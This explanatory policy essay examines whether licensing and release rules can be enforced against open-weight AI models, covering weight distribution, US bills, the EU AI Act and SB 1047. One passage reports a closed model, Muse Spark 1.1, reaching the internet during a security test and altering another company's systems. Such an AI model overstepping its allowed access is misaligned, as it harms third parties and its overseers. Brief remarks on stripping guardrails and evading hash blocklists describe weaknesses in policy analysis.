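# Can licensing rules be enforced against open-weight AI models?

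## What is being licensed, and how do model weights spread?

The AI model behind a chatbot consists mainly of weights, which are numbers learned in training. Some developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Some proposals for regulating AI would require developers to get a government's permission before releasing a powerful model. Such a rule would be hardest to apply to open-weight models, because people can copy the weights.

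Training begins with random numbers and adjusts them, over a huge body of text or images, until the model predicts well. The resulting numbers, called weights, are stored in large tables with billions of entries. Running the model also takes a separate program, the inference software, which reads the weights and does the arithmetic that turns a question into an answer. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024), a legal study of the conditions that developers attach to their models, notes that someone who has the weights can usually rewrite this program easily. So anyone with the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model.

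*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as open if its weights are widely available, even when the developer keeps the training data and code private or forbids certain uses. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fits that description. Moonshot released the weights on July 27, 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*), but it has not released the full training data. K3's 2.8 trillion weights, at about half a byte each, fill roughly 1.4 terabytes, the size given in Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*.

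### Two meanings of "licence"

A state licence is a government's permission to develop, release or export a model. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told the American company Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). It could do that because both models were closed and customers reached them only through a service. Published weights cannot be switched off this way, and Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* states that neither the company that published them nor a government can take them back.

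A copyright licence is a permission that the developer gives to users. The best-known ones, MIT and Apache 2.0, come from ordinary software and are permissive, meaning that they let people use, change and share the work with very few conditions. Other developers add an acceptable use policy, a list of things that users may not do with the model. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) collected such policies from 30 developers and counted 127 distinct prohibitions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim et al., 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a website that hosts model files for download). It found permissive licences on 61.4% of them and a use policy on only 21.2%.

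A copyright licence cannot substitute for a state licence because the developer sets its terms. A state licence would restrict the developer, whereas copyright terms restrict other people, if they restrict anyone. A developer who wants to publish with almost no conditions can choose the MIT licence.

It is doubtful that copyright terms can control what happens to model weights after release in the United States. Copyright protects what a human author created, but a developer chooses only the data and the method, and an automated process sets the weights. Henderson and Lemley conclude that weights are probably outside copyright for that reason. They add that the statute excludes procedures and methods of operation, which is roughly what weights are.

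Copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros of an ordinary program, even though no human types it out. Henderson and Lemley argue that this protection doesn't extend to weights, because object code is a mechanical translation of something a programmer wrote and weights are not. Their distinction seems sound to me in principle, but no court has settled it.

 

Chae and colleagues, writing in 2026, still report no settled precedent.

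If copyright does not protect the weights, a developer must rely on contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who gets the weights from a friend or another website has made no agreement with the developer. Even people who download directly from the developer may not be bound, because US courts have generally been sceptical of terms placed behind a link without real notice to the user.

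Enforcement has also gone badly in practice. Meta at first sent copyright takedown notices to unofficial pages hosting its open-weight Llama models. According to Henderson and Lemley, it gave up as copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices. They knew of no developer that had gone to court over its responsible-use terms, even where the misuse was plain. They describe California's AI Transparency Act as requiring a developer to revoke a user's licence within 96 hours of learning that the user has disabled the system's hidden content labels. The user would still have the model file after losing the licence.

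### One release, step by step

A release like that of Kimi K3 starts with a training run. The laboratory is responsible for the run, and it is a company with an address and staff. A run of this size also needs a large data centre, whose operator regulators can also identify. A regulator could require notice of the run, safety tests, protection of the weights against theft, or a government licence before training begins. The usual trigger for such rules is a compute threshold, a set amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Existing disclosure laws set thresholds of 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in California's law on frontier models.

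Next, the laboratory uploads the file to a hub. Until then it controls every copy, barring theft, so this is the natural point to require that an authority review and approve the model before release. Once the hub accepts the file, it becomes a responsible party. A regulator could require it to ask for proof of approval, identify uploaders or take a model down, though how well hubs monitor what they host is a separate question. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) puts Hugging Face at 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026.

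Copies then multiply without much deliberate choice by anyone. A programmer typically writes a model's name into a program, which downloads the weights on its first run and keeps them on the disk. Companies store their own copies so that their products keep working if the hub goes down. Some sites host mirrors, which are copies for users who reach the hub slowly or not at all. A regulator could order a mirror's operator to delete the file if it can identify the operator and has jurisdiction over them. Far more people have a copy on disk, and few of them would think of themselves as distributors. Kapoor and colleagues note that a developer and its distribution channels can together stop further downloads but cannot revoke existing copies.

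Many downloaders also change the file. Quantization, the most common form of compression, stores each weight with less precision so the model fits on smaller machines. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, and merging blends the weights of several models into one. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models on Hugging Face, annotators counted a model as derived if it took another model's weights and then went through any of these processes, but not if it only shared a design or code.

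These derivative models have derivatives of their own. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traces the derivatives of one IBM language model. That model had eighteen direct derivatives, five fine-tuned and thirteen quantized. Only two of the eighteen had derivatives themselves, but the total reached 146 over five generations. Across Hugging Face, licences tended to shift from restrictive to permissive from parent to derivative, sometimes contrary to the parent model's terms.

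The responsible party here is whoever publishes a derivative, which may be a company or a student. A regulator could require publishers to declare the parent model or seek a new approval. There is good reason to require a new approval, because the original covers only the version that the authority reviewed. Henderson and Lemley cite an experiment in which removing 3% of a model's weights was enough to strip out its safety guardrails. Requiring publishers to declare the parent would change current practice considerably. Bin Adil and Aamir, drawing on an earlier mapping of the hub, report that more than 60% of its models document no parent.

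Some of those who download a model become inference hosts, which run it on their own servers and charge customers per use. Hosts matter most for very large models. K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights at a time, but running it still takes a server with several graphics processors, and Digital Trends expected cloud providers and larger companies to be the first to offer it at scale. A host knows which models it serves, so a regulator could require it to refuse unapproved ones. The regulator could also require it to check who its customers are and keep records. A cloud company that only rents out machines may not know what its customers run on them, so it is less able to block unapproved models.

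The last step is private use on the user's own machine, where the user is the only responsible party and nobody else observes what happens. A legislature could forbid possessing or running an unapproved model, but the authorities would have to learn of a breach from a seized computer or something the user published. Size offers some protection, since few households could run a model as large as K3, but a small or heavily compressed model can run on a good laptop.

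The sequence repeats. In November 2026, a little over three months after K3, Moonshot put the weights of a successor on Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

### Torrents and file hashes

People can also share weights without a hub, through a torrent network, in which users download pieces of a file from one another. Kapoor and colleagues note that people can do this even when the developer objects.

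BitTorrent relies on hashes. A hash function is a fixed formula that turns any file into a short string, which serves as the file's fingerprint. With SHA-256, a common choice, the string is 256 bits long whether the input is a single sentence or a terabyte of weights. When someone first shares a file, their software cuts it into many pieces, computes the hash of each one, and lists these hashes in a small description. The hash of that description identifies the torrent.

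Another user's software uses that identifier to find computers that hold some of the pieces, and downloads different pieces from different people. It checks every piece against the listed hash and throws away any that do not match, so users can accept data from strangers. While downloading, it also uploads the pieces it already has. Finding other users once depended on a central server that kept a list of them, but current software can spread that list over the users' own computers.

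Index sites let people look up torrents by name. They store the torrents' descriptions, or only their identifiers, not the files. A regulator could order an index site to delete an entry, or order internet providers to block the site, but users already sharing the file would continue. The regulator could also pursue those users, whose internet addresses are visible to others in the exchange, but each success would remove only one copy. The person who started the torrent cannot withdraw it. The file stays available as long as the users online hold all its pieces between them.

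A torrent also becomes unavailable this way, without anyone ordering its removal, if everyone with a full set of pieces loses interest and stops sharing. Volunteers need a lot of storage and bandwidth to share a 1.4-terabyte file, so the largest models may not stay available on a torrent network as long as a song or film does.

If a regulator circulated a list of the hashes of forbidden files for hubs and hosts to block, the list would catch only exact copies. Hash functions mix the input through many rounds so that every bit affects the whole output, and changing a single bit of a file changes about half of the 256 bits in its hash. They are designed this way because, if similar files had similar hashes, a forger could adjust a fake step by step until its hash matched the genuine one. Altering one of K3's 2.8 trillion weights would make no noticeable difference to how the model behaves,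 but the altered file would get past the blocklist. Ordinary quantization also changes the hash, even when no one is trying to evade the blocklist.

Comparing the weights themselves works much better. Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that samples weights at matching positions in two models and measures how closely they agree. A perfect match scores 1, and unrelated models score near 0. A quantized copy of Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

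In a test of 15 published models, the tool identified the correct parent for all 13 that had one to find and produced no false positives.

That is a small test by two independent researchers, who do not claim that the tool would catch someone deliberately disguising a model. The tool also cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers without copying its weights. It needs access to the model's file, so it can help at a hub or an inference host but not on a disk in somebody's home. Each time the weights move, a state licence or a pre-release approval must therefore be enforced against a different party with different legal risks. At which of these steps can a rule be enforced?

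## What have licensing proposals required of open releases?

Whether a government can enforce a rule depends on what the rule requires and who must comply. Since 2023, senators, researchers and the head of OpenAI have proposed licences, tests or approvals for powerful AI models in the United States. Congress has enacted none of them. Most are outlines, but two are bills with definitions that a court could apply. Both bills treat publishing the weights of a large enough model as releasing it. Neither would create a government licence for models. One would make developers submit their models for testing, and the other would make them publish reports. Developers could then normally release the weights without anyone's approval.

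### The outlines of 2023

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. According to Crowell & Moring's *Overview of the First U.S. Senate Hearing on the Oversight of A.I*, he suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models "above a threshold of capabilities". The suggestion did not specify the threshold, or whether putting a model's weights online would count as a release in the same sense as opening a chatbot to the public.

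Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) developed the idea in detail. Some of its 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft at the time. The paper defines frontier AI models as highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety, for example by enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon. Under its proposal, a developer would need a government licence to deploy such a model widely, and perhaps another to develop it. The paper counts open-weight release, which it calls open-sourcing, as broad deployment, so a laboratory would need permission before publishing a frontier model's weights.

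Anderljung and colleagues argue for treating open releases strictly because the most advanced models of 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars to create and far less to run, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build one. They still call open-sourcing an important public good, because it makes models cheap to use and lets academics study them. For frontier models they propose something like the embargo that security researchers observe when they keep quiet about a software flaw until the company has fixed it. Developers would hold back potentially dangerous capabilities until they could show that deployment was safe. The comparison is imperfect because a company can usually patch a flaw within weeks, but nobody can patch a model on other people's disks, so for some models the embargo might never end.

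A licence to deploy would not cover theft or leaks, which is one reason the authors also consider licensing development. In February 2023 Meta announced its LLaMA model and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. Within a week users had posted the weights on several websites, against Meta's terms. A development licence could have required better security beforehand. The authors cite the US Federal Select Agent Program as a precedent. It requires most people who possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens to register with the government, follow handling rules and accept inspections. Unlike that programme, the licence they describe would bind only developers, not others who hold the weights.

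Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities and thought it could be excessive for the systems that existed then. They suggest 10^26 FLOP as an initial marker because they believed no existing model had used that much computation. They concede that their definition is too imprecise for a statute. For enforcement, they list publicly naming violators, fines, exclusion from the market and loss of the licence. These sanctions work against a company that sells access to its model but not against weights already online.

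In a footnote they quote Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who wanted the government to be able to say that tools above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared around the world". Of the 2023 licensing proposals described here, his restricts open release most directly.

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for AI legislation. According to a summary from Blumenthal's office, companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, they would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, govern their data and report incidents. The framework also provides for private lawsuits, according to Akin's *Sens.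 Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023).

The licensing part does not deal with published weights. The senators also wanted export controls and sanctions to limit the transfer of technology to adversary nations. These might have mattered more to open developers, because anyone who posts weights on a public site transfers them to every country.

### The bill that names open-source release

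On September 29, 2025, the same two senators introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the US Senate. It would cover any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines "deploy" as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system outside the developer's custody, "including by releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system". The earlier outlines had left open whether such releases were covered.

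It also defines a developer broadly, as any person who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. Developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and supply whatever it needed on request, which could include code, training data and weights. No person could deploy a system without meeting these duties. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of violation, with no upper limit. A graduate student in violation for 30 days would face the same minimum fine as a large company, $30 million.

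The programme would give each participant a formal report on the risks found, but it would not let the Secretary of Energy refuse a release. A developer whose model did badly in testing could publish the weights the same week and still be in compliance. The senators left licensing to a later act of Congress. Within 360 days, the Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing requirements.

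### A White House review without open weights

Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call in June 2026 that President Trump had signed an executive order days earlier to establish voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. According to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026), published in the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES, the White House had no plan by early August to publish the framework for these reviews, and open-weight models made by US companies were reportedly exempt.

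MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reads the exclusion as also covering Chinese models. He attributes it partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. Some officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged copying of American models by distillation. The campaign opposed these restrictions by defending open models in general. Because the framework is secret, nobody outside the government can check the exclusion's exact scope, and both accounts of it are hedged.

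If the reports are right, whether the government examines a model before release depends on how the company plans to distribute it. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1 is closed. During a security test, a contractor's mistake let it reach the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. The exclusion would exempt 1.2 from a review that applies to closed models like 1.1, even though Meta could not withdraw 1.2 if it found a serious problem after release.

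One argument for the exclusion is that users can strip out an open-weight model's guardrails, so reviewers who tested the guarded version would learn little about the version that criminals would run. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning or distillation. This reply is weakened because the owner of a closed model can at least watch for such attempts. A better answer is that reviewers could test an open model with its guardrails already removed, so that the results describe the model as the public could use it.

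The review has no formal penalty. MacCarthy still calls it voluntary in name only, because companies that refuse to cooperate risk export controls or some other intervention, and the Commerce Department's June directive to Anthropic had shown that it would use such controls on a model.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the most detailed proposal on July 23, 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), takes up one part of a much longer discussion draft they released in June. It defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing weights clearly fits this definition, since downloaders can copy and modify them. The bill also lists "releasing a model weight"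 as an example of a substantial modification, so a company that first offered a model as a closed service and later published its weights might have to report on it a second time.

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. The duties grow with the developer's size:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on a model before or when it deploys it, and must tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents within 72 hours.
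- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, commission a yearly audit and register with the department.
- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must hire an independent verification organisation that assesses it at least every six months.

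The only licences in the bill are for these verification organisations. Registration comes closest to a licence for developers, since a large developer must pay a fee and may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current statement on file. But the statement covers matters such as the company's owners and addresses, and the department cannot reject it because of what a model can do. The sponsors say in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, that tying the duties to spending protects smaller innovators from red tape. The link to spending also means that a smaller laboratory above the compute threshold could publish weights without assessing catastrophic risk, because its report would have to include assessments made under a risk plan, but only large developers must have such a plan.

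A separate section of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a release by suspending or restricting a model on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident of certain kinds, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days, and a final order after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on a new finding. Ordinary breaches of the reporting duties would carry civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The limit would rise to $10 million for breaching an emergency order, and a wilful breach would be a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

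For open weights, an order would be fully effective only before publication, because afterwards it can stop the developer's own distribution but not the spread of existing copies. However, the developer may publish its report at the same time as the weights, so the Secretary might first learn of the model when it can no longer be recalled. The government would probably know earlier about the largest companies' models, because large developers must send regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and a verification organisation has 72 hours to refer an imminent danger to the Secretary.

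Commerce could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, so if a dangerous model someday needs only 10^25 operations, Congress would have to amend the act to cover it. Anderljung and colleagues had warned in 2023 that better data and algorithms, as well as more compute, can produce state-of-the-art models.

### A Senate draft and a new Congress

In September 2026 Senate negotiators were considering a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Reuters based its report on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and a company could challenge a decision to block its model in federal court. Senators John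 Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar led the talks, and they had not settled how much power the government would hold or who would test the models.

This would come closer to pre-release approval than any other congressional proposal of 2026. The negotiators had not published a text, and the reported terms do not define release. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies whose models the bill would cover, and all three keep their most advanced models closed.

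*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Citing Politico, it adds that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors, and expand incident reporting. None of the reported changes concerns published weights, but the new text is known only through Politico's report.

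The July bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting, and from requiring approval before a release. Trahan's version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. That change could matter to open developers, because California or New York might then be free to require approval before a release.

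Pressure to let the government halt AI models is growing. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked that the government be able to stop the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks, and more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus. But both existing bills lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, and Democrats alone lack the two-thirds majority in each chamber needed to override a veto.

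### Anonymous publishers, re-uploaders and derivative models

The table sets the proposals side by side.

| Proposal | Who must apply or report | Trigger | Does publishing weights count as release? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony, May 2023 | Developers | A capability threshold, not set | Not settled | Not settled |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Developers | Possible dangerous capabilities; 10^26 FLOP as a first marker | Yes | Fines, loss of licence, exclusion from the market |
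| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | Companies | Sophisticated general-purpose models or high-risk uses | Not addressed | Action by the oversight body; private lawsuits |
| Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Any person who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system | More than 10^26 operations | Yes, by name | At least $1 million a day |
| White House review, 2026 (unpublished) | Developers who volunteer | New frontier models | Open weights reportedly exempt | None formally |
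| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 (revision unpublished) | Entities that train a frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Yes | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for breach of an emergency order |
| Senate draft, September 2026 (unpublished) | Developers of the most advanced models | Most advanced capabilities | Unknown | Unknown; the government could block a release |

Every proposal assumes that the government can find the developer. Few anonymous groups could afford to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, so an anonymous publisher would more likely be someone who leaked the weights, as happened with LLaMA. The FRONTIER Act would require the company to report the theft but has no penalty for the person who posts the weights. An emergency order must identify the developer and takes effect when the government serves it, so it cannot take effect against an unknown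 uploader. Neither bill requires a model hub to ask who its uploaders are.

The Senate bill is unclear about someone who re-uploads an unchanged copy. It forbids any "person" to deploy without compliance, but it defines deployment as an act of a developer, and a re-uploader has not designed or modified anything. The definition of a developer might still include them through the word "owns". If weights are outside copyright, as Henderson and Lemley argue, it is hard to say what owning a model means beyond having a copy. On a broad reading, everyone who passes on a covered model would owe at least $1 million a day, while on a narrow one they would owe nothing. Under the House bill, re-uploaders have no reporting duties because they have not trained a model. An emergency order binds outsiders only if they know of it and act "in concert or participation" with the developer, so it would not bind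 a stranger who independently re-uploads an old download.

Both bills also extend to derivative models, but neither makes clear which developers are covered. The Senate bill covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a system without defining the phrase, so a fine-tuner could not tell in advance whether it applied. The House bill counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning toward a model's total computation. A small company that spent an afternoon fine-tuning a downloaded model might therefore count as a frontier developer, because the model's total is over the threshold, or it might not, because the company itself used only a tiny fraction of that computation.

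An emergency order under the House bill would extend by default to every fine-tuned, quantized, pruned or merged version of the model, and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. The sponsors evidently had distillation and compression in mind, but they did not widen the list of people an order binds. If a student with no link to the laboratory had quantized the model a month before the order, the order would cover the student's version but would not bind the student.

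## Could a licence bind individuals, nonprofits and fine-tuners?

A legislature can write a release rule that covers private individuals, as the European Union did in its AI Act. Under the Act, the provider of a model can be any natural or legal person who develops it and places it on the market under their own name, even free of charge. The European Commission (2025) confirms in its guidelines that someone who develops a model and uploads it to another party's hub is its provider.

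In practice, compute thresholds keep most individuals and nonprofits outside the stricter rules. Lawmakers like these thresholds because a developer can estimate its compute before training starts, and because only a very well-funded organisation can reach 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. They also exempt small developers without requiring a legal definition of "small". But because the thresholds identify developers who can build a powerful model from scratch, they miss those who start from one that somebody else has published.

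### What it costs to modify a frontier model

Developers train a language model on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the computer performs roughly six operations per weight: two to make a prediction and four to work out how the weight contributed to the error. So, approximately:

training compute = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Suppose a developer trains a 200-billion-weight frontier model on 100 trillion tokens. Somebody then downloads the weights and fine-tunes them on 100,000 example conversations of 1,000 tokens each, going through the set three times, for a total of 300 million tokens. Suppose also that one chip sustains 5 × 10^14 operations per second and rents for $2.50 an hour.

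| | Training from scratch | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 100 trillion | 300 million |
| Compute | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 67 million | 200 |
| Rental cost | about $167 million | about $500 |

Fine-tuning takes about 1/333,000 as much computation as training the original model, and eight chips can finish it in roughly a day. *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire* (Duan, Du and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that training from scratch at 10^25 FLOP takes thousands of graphics processors several months, while a single processor can be enough to adapt the result. One reason adapting a model takes so little computation is that many people train only an adapter, a small file of extra weights that works alongside the unchanged original.

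Some modifications, such as quantization or deleting a small share of the weights, need no training, so they would count as zero under a rule that measures training compute.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a well-funded research nonprofit in Seattle, trained its open model OLMo 2 32B, which has 32 billion weights, on about 6 trillion tokens. By the formula, that took roughly 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1% of the threshold in the two American bills and 12% of the threshold for the EU's strictest duties. A nonprofit like Ai2 would not have to deal with an American testing programme unless its budget grew enormously.

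### The EU's exemption for open models

The AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models but does not require anyone to get permission before releasing a model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10^23 FLOP of training compute as the rough threshold at which a model that generates language, images or video counts as general-purpose, and OLMo 2 32B exceeds it.

Providers of open models are exempt from some of these duties. They do not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and a provider outside the EU does not have to appoint a representative there. They must still adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The summary should take Ai2 little work, since it already publishes its training data.

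To qualify for the exemption, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. Its copyright licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or requires very large companies to ask for separate permission. Meta's Llama 3 licence, which Duan and colleagues quote, forbids using the model to improve any other large language model, and that restriction would probably disqualify it too. The guidelines allow proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses, and they let a developer verify who its users are if it does not discriminate unfairly. A developer could therefore screen its downloaders and keep the exemption, but the licence must still let them redistribute the model.

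Iana Kazeeva's *Perspectives for Open Source AI* (2026) finds the Act's open-source exemptions very limited and argues that the law discourages people from contributing to open-source projects based in Europe. The two duties that still apply to exempt models below the systemic-risk threshold do not look prohibitive. Her complaint about uncertainty is stronger, because the detailed conditions for the exemptions come from guidelines that do not bind courts.

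In July 2023, before the Act passed, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that grew out of an online volunteer community, joined GitHub, Hugging Face and others in a paper on the proposed rules. The paper asked EU lawmakers for proportionate duties on what were then called foundation models, and for separate treatment of open-source development. The concern is reasonable because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. An audit or a documentation system takes a similar amount of work whether the developer has thirty employees or thirty thousand.

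Volunteer projects also have to establish who the provider is. Under the guidelines, it is usually the coordinator of a collaboration, but it may be the collaboration itself. A lone hobbyist might argue that the Act does not apply because it covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. That argument might fail, because the guidelines list a first upload to a public hub as an example of placing a model on the market.

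The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, meaning models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this group once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model adversarially, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A nonprofit whose model passed the threshold could argue that the model is much less capable than the most advanced ones. The nonprofit would have to prove this, and its duties would continue while the Commission considered the argument.

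The threshold may soon apply to more developers. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite requests from experts and EU governments (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act says little about people who modify someone else's model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

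In the worked example, one third of 1.2 × 10^26 is 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The fine-tuner used 3.6 × 10^20, about 1/110,000 of that, and so has no duties as a provider. Both runs involve the same 200 billion weights, so the number of weights cancels out, and the fine-tuner would cross the threshold only by using more than a third of the original training data, here more than 33 trillion tokens. The Commission chose a relative threshold because a modification that uses a given amount of data takes more compute on a large model than on a small one, so a fixed threshold would have treated the same modification differently depending on the model's size.

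If a modifier cannot know or estimate the original compute, the guidelines substitute one third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original has systemic risk. A company that spends 5 × 10^24 FLOP adapting the example model has used only 4% of the original compute, so it is not a provider if it knows the figure. Oddly, if it cannot find out or estimate the figure, it becomes a provider because it is over the substitute threshold. Open developers could spare their larger users this problem by publishing their training compute.

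If a modification meets the test, the modifier's duties depend on the original model. For an ordinary model, the documentation only has to cover the modification and the new data. For a model with systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the safety duties and must notify the European Commission. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test, which it describes as mainly forward-looking.

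Its reasoning for systemic-risk models is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above one third will change the risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effect of smaller modifications. That is fair for the most worrying small modification, the removal of guardrails, because any laboratory that publishes weights knows that somebody will soon remove them and can test the model in that state before release. But the one-third test cannot place a duty on the person who removes the guardrails, because it measures effort and removing them takes very little.

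Several people can also modify a model in turn, as happened with the IBM model that Laufer and colleagues traced. Read literally, the test applies to the compute used for each modification separately, so a long line of fine-tuners could change a model a great deal without any of them becoming a provider.

The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. The July amendments that postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems did not change that date, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on August 29. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set went to more than 30 AI companies that had neither published training-data summaries nor taken part in informal talks. Open-source providers must publish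 that summary too, but companies are the easiest to locate and fine.

### California's SB 1047

California's legislature came closer to making original developers responsible for what other people do with their models. In August 2024 it passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Someone who spent over $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, would have become the developer of a new covered model, with all of a developer's duties.

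The bill's definition of a covered model derivative included unmodified copies of a model, copies combined with other software, and the products of smaller fine-tuning runs. Before releasing a covered model, its developer had to take reasonable care to keep the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer could not release the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of such a harm.

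SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown, but only of training and of the copies and derivatives they controlled. Publishing a model's weights would therefore not have breached this duty.

Under this bill, the $500 fine-tune in the example would have created a derivative. The fine-tuner would have had no duties as a developer, and the laboratory would have had to consider, before publishing, what people could do to its model for $500. This places the duty on the one party that an authority can find and that can act before the weights spread. The duty has to apply before release because, as Chae and colleagues note, developers of open-weight models often have no practical way to monitor or correct what others do with a model afterwards.

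Opponents objected that it is unfair to hold the maker of a general tool responsible for strangers' changes to it, and that developers would respond by keeping their weights private. Reasonable care is a milder standard than liability for every harm, so a laboratory that had tested its model thoroughly would have had a defence. But the bill left unclear what reasonable care could mean for a capable model whose safeguards anyone can remove cheaply. A developer could try to leave dangerous material out of the training data. If that did not work, the only careful choice might be not to publish the model, and the duty would then affect the most dangerous open models in much the same way as the refusal of a state licence.

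Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. Lowering the threshold would address his objection but would also cover the small developers it was meant to exempt. In 2025 California instead enacted a narrower disclosure law for frontier models.

### Who uploads models

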